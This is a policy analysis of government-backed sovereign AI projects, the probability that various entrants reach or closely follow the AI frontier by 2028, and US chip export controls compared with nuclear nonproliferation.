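### What governments have built so far

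CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments added 41 in the first half of 2026. But the effort is spread thinly, since two-fifths of the countries have only one project. Most of the new projects (80%) provide infrastructure, such as data centres, rather than models.

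CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index behind that analysis, lists 21 projects that train a model from random weights, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS says all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Parameter counts are a poor measure of ability, but a 40-fold gap is hard to overcome with better methods. Most other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model, most commonly Meta's Llama.

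The money is even more concentrated than the projects. CNAS finds that the ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and that the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, less than a tenth of what a close follower needs for one year. Even these figures overstate spending, since they mix announced plans with money already spent.

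South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the most ambitious models in the index. A group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained it on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, rising to 1,536, over about 73 days. That is at most

*1,536 × 73 × 24 ≈ 2.7 million chip-hours*,

almost the same as DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. The project used fewer than 1% of the chips that a typical close follower keeps running, and a second project of the same size would use no more. Money for one training run doesn't pay for the constant experiments behind a competitive model.

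Many governments have good reasons not to try to reach the frontier. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch. The model trails the frontier, but a version adapted by the canton of Ticino translated confidential documents better than one of Meta's models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can run open-weight models on its own hardware for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt one to a national language for single-digit millions. They conclude that no state outside the two leaders is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

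### Rich states with few researchers

Lack of money is clearly not holding back the Gulf states. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and that Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to invest more than $100 billion. The Emirati sum alone would fund a close follower for more than 30 years at today's prices.

The Gulf states lack a core team that stays. Ten people with recent experience of frontier training, working for three years at a developer in Abu Dhabi, would probably reduce its lag more than another 100,000 chips would. The Falcon project hired such people but did not keep them.

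After staff, the next shortage is of chips that a local developer may use as it likes. OpenAI is the listed user of the large Abu Dhabi campus. The government's cloud project, which CNAS lists at $3.54 billion, has just over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents if they match those in Colossus 2. That is about 5% of what a close follower needs, and the government plans to use the chips for public services.

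Falcon is also the strongest evidence that money can make up for a shortage of skilled people, because a team hired largely from abroad took it to the top of an open-weight ranking. A Gulf fund could go further today by buying a developer or hiring a whole team, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Systems that automate research may also reduce the number of people needed. But the Gulf states have seemed more interested in investing in leading developers than in competing with them, so if a fund bought a developer, the team would probably stay abroad and the fund's home country would not reach the frontier.

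### Middle-sized economies with researchers

France, Britain, South Korea, Japan, India and Canada have enough capable people for a DeepSeek-sized team, but none has yet given a single local developer enough chips for several years. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for the European Union, whose member states lead in every layer of AI except computing hardware. It concludes that almost no country can control every layer itself. The report's publishers receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all gain if countries accept depending on foreign suppliers, but the facts about chips are hard to dispute.

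Mistral is the strongest developer in the group. In September 2026, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, which is worth about $3.5 billion and would fund a close follower for roughly nine months. Technologist's *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (2026) notes that the gap to the leading American companies is still large. Mistral can earn money in the meantime, since it already serves more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC.

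Reflection's result makes Mistral's chances look better than Mistral's budget suggests. If about $4 billion was enough to bring Reflection, a two-year-old American company, within ten months of the frontier, Mistral's new money might do the same for Mistral. Mistral is at a disadvantage in Paris, but it already has an experienced team.

South Korea is the only one of the six with a plan for enough chips. If the government gave one developer half of the 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised, instead of dividing them as planned, that developer would have about 325,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity would be the next constraint.

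Britain struggles to keep the AI companies and skilled people it produces. Chatham House, a London think tank, gives the example of DeepMind, which grew with help from British universities and investors before Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Skilled people then left for the United States or moved from universities into industry. Chatham House thinks a single frontier laboratory founded in Britain could transform the country's prospects. Such a laboratory would probably have to raise most of its money from Americans, because private AI investment in 2024 was $4.5 billion in Britain, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States.

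The table gives the author's judgement of each country's chance of having a close follower at the end of 2028.

| Country | What it has | What holds it back most | Close follower by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral and its new money | Chips for several years ahead | 12% |
| South Korea | Promised chips, memory makers, several model projects | Chips spread over too many developers | 10% |
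| Britain | People from Google DeepMind | Long-term money for a local company | 4% |
| Japan | Large public spending | A core team with recent frontier experience | 3% |
| Canada | Cohere and strong universities | Money, then people leaving | 2% |
| India | 11 projects, the most of any country | Chips and money for any one project | 1–2% |

I estimate a 25% probability that at least one of the six countries succeeds. The figure would be about 29% if their chances were independent, but all six need the same chips and compete with the same employers for workers.

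These figures are far above the 1–2% over five years that past clusters suggest for a typical country. They are higher because France and South Korea already have developers that train large models, and because Reflection shows that it now costs less to just qualify as a close follower. If Beam turns out to be much weaker than Reflection says, France's chance should fall by about half.

South Korea is the most plausible exception to the rule that a shortage of chips holds these countries back. If its chips arrive on time and its developers still trail the frontier by more than a year, a shortage of experienced people was holding it back.

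### Pooled projects

Several countries could share one model, as *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues. The essay is on the OECD's AI website but gives its authors' views, not the organisation's. It compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and serving the model to printing copies. Countries can therefore share the cost of training and then each run their own copy. If ten countries split the $4.7 billion budget, each would pay less than half a billion dollars a year.

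The essay points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent because it includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies. The essay also lists public computing that members could combine. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips match the ones in Colossus 2, five gigafactories would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a close follower at the end of 2028, if the threshold grows 2.5-fold a year, but only a tenth of what reaching the frontier would require. The 2027 date looks optimistic, since the European Commission had not asked for formal proposals by mid-2026.

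In its default forecast, Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts in 2031. The share located in Europe would rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just above 5%. France would have 37% of the European total in 2031, or about 2% of the world's. That is twice the share a close follower seems to need and half the share xAI had when it led one index.

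In a second scenario, Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and reaches 15%, mostly by reducing the American share. Both forecasts assume that companies will build most of the sites they have announced. They also count computing power by location, though American companies may rent much of it.

A coalition could therefore have enough chips in total but none that a single project controls. The binding input is an organisation with the authority to commit the members' chips and money for several years, which is hard to agree on because each government will want its own sites, suppliers and staff to benefit. The next constraint is putting a core team in one place, because members will also want to spread the jobs among themselves.

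Advocates can point to Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which both succeeded even though their members disagreed, but both took a long time. Airbus started in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003. ITER, the fusion project that the essay also cites, is years behind schedule. Slow decisions would hurt a project that has to double its chips every nine months much more than they would hurt an aircraft maker.

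An ordinary company may be the more promising way to pool resources. Mistral's investors already include a South Korean electronics group, the Dutch machine maker ASML, a European growth fund and the state of Luxembourg. Its managers can sign a computing contract without approval from several national parliaments.

### Probabilities for the end of 2028

The probabilities below are the author's judgement, not the output of a model. Each is the chance that, at the end of 2028, at least one developer of that type holds the level on at least two broad indexes with a model it trained from random weights. "New American firm" excludes xAI and the nine companies whose lag is already under a year. The Chinese row includes existing companies because several are already close followers.

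| Type of entrant | At the frontier | Close follower or better | Observation that would move the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New American firm | 12% | 85% | A contract for more than a million H100-equivalents over several years (up) |
| Chinese firm | 30% | 97% | Beijing clears large imports of American chips (up), or Moonshot goes nine months without a major release (down) |
| Gulf state | under 1% | 7% | Thirty experienced people sign long contracts with a local developer that has its own chip licence (up) |
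| Middle-sized economy with researchers | 2% | 25% | One local developer secures 200,000 H100-equivalents (up), or Mistral's next large model lags by 18 months (down) |
| Coalition | under 1% | 3% | Members give a single operator control of the budget and chips before the end of 2027 (up) |
| Any other country | under 1% | 3% | A local company's model appears within a year of the frontier on a private test (up) |

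Almost every type of entrant already includes distant developers, so the chance of reaching that level is close to 100%. A coalition can probably reach it too, since a group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM, a small model with 9 billion parameters, in 2024.

The gap between the two probability columns comes mostly from chips. No entrant in the table has a plan to get the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents that a frontier developer will probably need by then. The 12% for an American firm therefore reflects the chance that a new company raises money on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, or that the frontier slows down. The 30% for a Chinese firm takes into account Moonshot's record of doing well with few chips. It would be about half as high if private tests decided who is at the frontier.

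### How these forecasts could fail

A new technical path could make the thresholds wrong. If someone found a training method that needed a tenth of the chips, the middle-sized group would look much stronger. The leaders would use the same method, though, so entrants would narrow the gap only if extra chips stopped producing better models. A method that worked only with a kind of data or hardware that the leaders lacked would be more disruptive. If automated research instead sharply speeds up the leaders, a developer that improves at today's pace could drop from a close follower to a distant one within months, and the 25% forecast for middle-sized economies would be far too high.

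Supply could change suddenly in either direction. American officials restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres within a single month, and Beijing could release 600,000 chips just as quickly. A war or earthquake that stopped production in Taiwan would leave most developers with only the chips they already had. That would protect the present leaders for a while, but Chinese firms would still have Huawei's factories, so their share of new chips would rise sharply. If a leading company failed, its data centres could come onto the rental market, and a Gulf fund or a well-financed start-up could gain in weeks computing capacity that would normally take years to acquire.

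The hardest error to allow for is missing an unexpected founder. In early 2023, neither these ratios nor a count of national AI projects would have given a forecaster much reason to look at a hedge fund in Hangzhou. The fund already had chips for trading, and its owner decided to spend its profits on what became DeepSeek. Forecasters should therefore look for companies that already have chips and money for other purposes, such as trading firms, carmakers, telecoms companies and online retailers, and watch which of them start hiring researchers who have trained large models.

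## Working out what follows for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policy tries to limit how many actors obtain a dangerous capability, or to delay them. It works best when governments restrict an input that entrants lack, need badly and can't get elsewhere. The United States has taken this approach to China since October 2022, when it began barring sales of the most advanced AI chips.

### Which inputs a government can withhold

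An input is worth controlling if a government can deny entrants access to it, someone can detect when it moves, and entrants would take a long time to replace it. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

| Input | Can a government deny it? | Can anyone see it move? | How soon can an entrant replace it? | Value as a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, and the machines that make them | Mostly, because few companies make them and American rules reach nearly all of those | Partly, though customs records miss much of the smuggling | Around 2030 at the earliest | High |
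| Computing power rented abroad | Partly, since November 2026 | Partly, because an owner knows who pays but not always who is behind the customer | Within months, if another owner will rent | Medium |
| Data centres and electricity | Hardly, because many suppliers sell the parts | Yes, from satellites | One to four years | Low |
| Answers from leading models | Partly, by closing accounts | Partly | Within months, from open-weight models | Low |
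| Capital | Private money in part, a state's own budget not at all | Mostly, because large funding rounds are public | Within months, for a rich state | Low |
| Know-how | Hardly | Hardly | Many years for a country with few specialists | Lowest |

Chips rate highest partly because a developer needs a constant supply. The number of chips a frontier developer needs roughly triples each year, so a smuggled shipment that meets a tenth of its needs today will meet about a thirtieth next year. Know-how also goes out of date, but the people who have it keep learning.

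American law tries to control know-how through the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. But published research is exempt, and more than half of DeepSeek's authors had spent their whole careers in China, beyond the reach of American rules. Stricter visa rules can even make matters worse, because a researcher the United States turns away will probably work for someone else.

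Know-how has a low rating, but a shortage of it can still stop a country or firm. Such a shortage is the main thing holding back the Gulf states, although nobody is denying them know-how.

### American rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips American companies may sell to whom. It rates each chip by its "total processing performance", a measure of how fast the chip does arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000.

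Until January 2026, officials started from a presumption that they would refuse any application to sell advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory below a set speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips don't. The seller has to meet several conditions:

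- Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of the amount that the seller has shipped for use in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred organisations can't use the chips remotely.

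The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Beijing developer therefore has a better chance of buying H200s for a site in Inner Mongolia than for one in Malaysia.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the 50% cap allows between 787,000 and one million H200s. According to the paper, a million would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture itself this year. That implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, far below Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei alone. On Epoch AI's figure, a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output. On either estimate, the rule could at least double China's supply of new legal chips.

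IFP also calculates that selling chips to China can take more computing power from the United States than it gives China. The H200 uses the same memory as Nvidia's Blackwell B200, a much faster chip. If memory makers can't increase production, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s for American customers, and those B200s could together do 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the H200s. This applies only to newly made H200s, and Nvidia already had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025.

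The conditions matter only if officials enforce them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the bureau's head pressed staff to speed up approvals. Officials approved 879,000 chips in about six months, though Beijing's reluctance has kept many out of China.

The second large change was a rule on renting chips remotely, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the bureau had not treated providing computing power over the internet as an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy.

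The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. In H100s, that is about

*12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760*.

A close follower needs at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have to spread its work over more than 130 data centres to stay under the limit. Those data centres could not share work over a network, because the rule adds together sites that do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

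The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might be sent on to China, but it largely exempts buyers headquartered in the US. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. The bureau is taking comments until January, so the details may change.

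### Controls on models and pending laws

American export law has moved away from controlling models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of a worldwide licensing system for chips. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished most of it, including the category for model weights. The government has intervened with individual companies since the 2025 announcement, most notably in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners its two most advanced models.

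A milder bill would have the federal standards agency help companies counter foreign attempts to copy their models through distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance can improve a company's defences, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a copied model.

Congress is closer to acting on chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three of them:

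| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules |

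Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so these measures have a good chance of becoming law. But negotiators can still remove them, as they did with a similar chip measure last year after Nvidia lobbied against it.

### The case that the controls work

Since 2022, about 10% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in China. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other destinations under the new restrictions had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. These shares measure different things, but comparing them suggests that China might have about twice as many chips without the controls.

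Chinese developers have also said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot expects to release models more slowly if it loses access to computing abroad. Both companies may exaggerate to win sympathy or state support, but admitting a shortage makes them look weaker to customers and investors.

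Orders are probably better evidence. IFP reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. That is about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

The controls have been much better at limiting chips than at limiting models, since Moonshot reached the frontier on public measures anyway. The earlier formula for an entrant with a smaller budget gives a rough idea of the effect. If a leader's effective computing grows 7.2-fold each year and the controls halve a follower's chips, the follower's lag grows by

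*ln 2 / ln 7.2 ≈ 0.35 years*,

or about four months. That is close to the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026, so the controls could account for most of it. Like the formula, the estimate considers only computing, so it leaves out any methods that Chinese developers invented because they were short of chips, which would make the true effect smaller.

### The case against them

The most common objection to controls is probably weak for the next two years. The objection is that controls protect Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and whose spending pays for better Chinese chips. A shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei's output, and more customers won't quickly fix that. Beijing itself also protects Huawei by holding up imports of H200s that Washington has approved.

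The objection gets stronger towards 2030, when Huawei may have enough memory to make chips in large numbers. If extra sales now bring that date forward, the controls delay Chinese developers at first and help them later. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent this by restricting the machines China needs to expand production. But ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear the cost of a US policy.

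The second objection is that chips are being smuggled into China, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December that he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are reaching China illegally. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power, but the controls still make them expensive and hard to assemble into one large data centre.

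Tracking could help, and the physics is simple. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which replies with a coded signature that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip within

*d = (300,000 km per second × t) / 2*.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

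Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether chip tracking is practical. The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible in March, but Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but Faisal reports that it announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies abroad would have to use its chip-tracking software.

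The bill may achieve less than its title suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to require tracking and would accept any one of several methods, including "periodic" inspections. A data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about inspections is sound.

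The third objection is that Chinese firms could rent chips abroad, which was true until November. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that China had exploited such gaps for years. The strong Chinese models of 2026 are therefore better evidence of how controls worked with a large legal gap than of how the tighter rules will work. The new rule also depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and a Chinese company may be able to rent through a foreign one without the supplier knowing.

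Together, the objections suggest that the controls do delay China, but by less than the difference in chips would imply, and that the delay will shrink if China learns to make its own memory.

### Keeping others from the frontier and keeping a capability scarce

The value of a delay depends on what a government wants from it. It may want to keep rivals from having the best models of the day, or it may want to keep one dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in widely used software, out of most people's hands. These goals have different requirements, though people often discuss them together.

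| | Keeping others from the frontier | Keeping a fixed capability scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an entrant needs | Grows about 2.5-fold to threefold a year | Falls to about a third each year |
| Who could defeat the policy | A rival with enough chips, people and money | Anyone who publishes, sells or steals suitable weights |
| Effect of one leak | Fades within a year or two | Permanent |
| How long it could last | Years for most countries, though doubtful for China | Probably months |

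The first goal looks feasible. No country outside the United States and China is likely to have a frontier developer by the end of 2028, and chip controls are one of several reasons. A rival that buys enough chips to catch up once will fall behind again unless it can keep buying them.

The second goal gets harder every year, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds a year, a dangerous model that takes 200,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 7,400 in three years. The UAE government's cloud project already has more than that.

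Published weights usually arrive sooner than that, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Once a developer publishes its weights, others can run the model without training their own. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, which rent for around $70 an hour in total. Export controls that start at 760 chips don't affect a user running the model at that scale.

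A government would also have to stop every capable developer from publishing, because one release is enough. If *n* developers can build such a model and each has a chance *p* of publishing it within a year, independently of the others, the chance that none does is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

With six developers and a 30% chance each, the chance that none of them does so is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If controls reduced the number of developers to two, it would rise to 49%. The 30% is only an illustration, and developers in one country would probably change their policies together, so the real numbers could be much better or worse. But the calculation shows why having fewer developers helps, and why even a few may be too many.

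Chip controls still matter after a model is published because they also limit how many copies a user can run. A government that could run a million automated hackers is more dangerous than a criminal group that could run ten. But limiting copies gives little protection against an ability that does great harm even when used once.

The most realistic way to use the delay before a given capability spreads is to prepare for when it does. Z.ai's lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber tests gives some idea of how long software companies have to fix flaws before attackers can look for them with a free model. The delay could be longer if developers agreed not to publish the weights of models with certain abilities, but American chip rules can't make a Chinese company agree to that.

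### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the most familiar example of nonproliferation, and they have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, more than eighty years after the first test.

Part of the reason is a chokepoint in supply, since a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium and both are hard to make. In 1974 India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then agreed on common limits on exports through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

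Building nuclear weapons also took know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed American and British weapons designers and found that they relied heavily on judgement built up by working on actual designs and tests. Even with detailed information about the American bomb from spies, the Soviet Union needed until 1949 to test its own. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, the skill could fade and nuclear weapons could become, to some extent, uninvented. Large AI training runs depend on similar skills learned through practice.

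Governments also offered bargains. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The United States added security guarantees and pressure. In 1976, for example, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium extraction plant after Washington threatened to withdraw support for South Korea's civilian nuclear programme.

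AI chips are in one respect easier to control than the equipment for making nuclear material. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that many countries could build simple uranium centrifuges without importing much, so export controls alone couldn't stop them. By contrast, nobody makes modern AI chips in large numbers without TSMC or a few memory makers.

In other ways the comparison breaks down:

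- Nobody can copy enriched uranium, but anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. The know-how that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might fade is also partly stored in the weights, which don't forget it.
- The amount of uranium in a simple bomb has barely changed. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one, and that figure is not falling by two-thirds a year.
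- Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched it is. A chip that translates documents is identical to one that trains a frontier model, so an inspector would need to know what it is computing.
- Most countries lose little by giving up a weapon they would hope never to use. A country that gives up frontier AI may lose an industry, and also has to trust another country to supply it.

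The nuclear case is therefore a useful model for limiting who reaches the AI frontier, because reaching it depends on a scarce physical product, but it is a poor model for keeping a fixed level of capability scarce.

### Trading access for restraint

The strongest political objection to denial is that it drives other countries to develop the technology themselves. Britain is the classic example. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, but in 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets, even with allies. A few months later, Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958, when Britain could already build nuclear weapons without American help.

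Governments may react to AI rules in the same way. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 gave every ally a reason to want a model of its own. But national projects were already multiplying, and they will have little effect on the number of frontier developers. They could do more to spread a capability if several learned to build strong models and published the weights, but a model released a year after a similar Chinese one adds little danger.

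Predictable access for partners might remove much of their motive to fund a follower. A government that can rely on buying chips and model services for ten years has less reason to spend $4.7 billion a year on one. *The Compute Coalition* proposes that democracies speed up approval of each other's infrastructure investments, do joint research on AI safety and security, and share standards for reporting incidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the aim is to shift the balance towards democracies, not to build faster overall.

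American policy has so far been hard to predict, which makes it hard to plan a data centre that takes two years to build. A company planning one in Malaysia faced a worldwide licensing framework in January 2025, was told in May that the government wouldn't enforce it, and faced a new licence requirement in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told data-centre operators in May that they could keep using advanced chips "until further notice".

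The clearest access bargain so far is with the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly agreed to cut its AI ties with China. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The rule lists what each company may receive, so it is unclear how the rule fits with the reported limit of 100,000 chips a year for the Abu Dhabi campus.

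The rule also approved two AI companies based in the UAE, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. If they become American, any strong model they build would come from an American company under American law. The UAE would then have chips on its territory but no frontier developer of its own, which is roughly its position now.

This bargain is probably less risky than it looks, because the UAE mainly lacks staff, which a chip licence doesn't supply. Selling H200s to China is riskier, because a shortage of chips is what holds Chinese developers back. A government that wants to keep others from the frontier should therefore license chips more freely to countries limited by staff, provided it can check that the chips stay there.

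In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they later faced a security threat. Chip exports could carry a similar risk, because chips sold for running models can also train them, and the UAE may come to want its own developer after the Iranian attacks. Selling access to finished models is safer than selling chips, much as supplying reactor fuel is safer than supplying an enrichment plant. But partners will accept access without chips only if they believe the supplier won't cut them off again.

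### New firms inside the leading cluster

All of these rules sort buyers by country, so they barely restrict the most likely newcomer, a new American firm. The chance that one will be a close follower or better at the end of 2028 is about 85%, far higher than for any middle-sized country. Such a firm can buy chips without an export licence, and the November rule largely exempts it when it builds in Malaysia or Singapore. It can also publish its models' weights, as Reflection AI did with Beam in October, and users in any country can then download them.

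A policy to limit the number of capable developers would have to apply at home as well. Most new firms rent their computing power, and five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's supply, so the government could require the hyperscalers to report or check any customer that rents enough chips for a frontier training run. Under the H200 rule, Chinese buyers already have to screen their own customers. The government could also set requirements for the models themselves, such as outside testing before release and stronger security for their weights, whichever country the developer comes from.

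Both would be harder to pass than chip controls, because they would burden American companies and could protect the current leaders from competition. Limiting entry also concentrates power, so a government that fears a dangerous capability may prefer to let new firms start and restrict what they can publish. For now, a model that trails the frontier by ten months can spread from New York to every country on the embargo list without anyone breaking a chip export rule.
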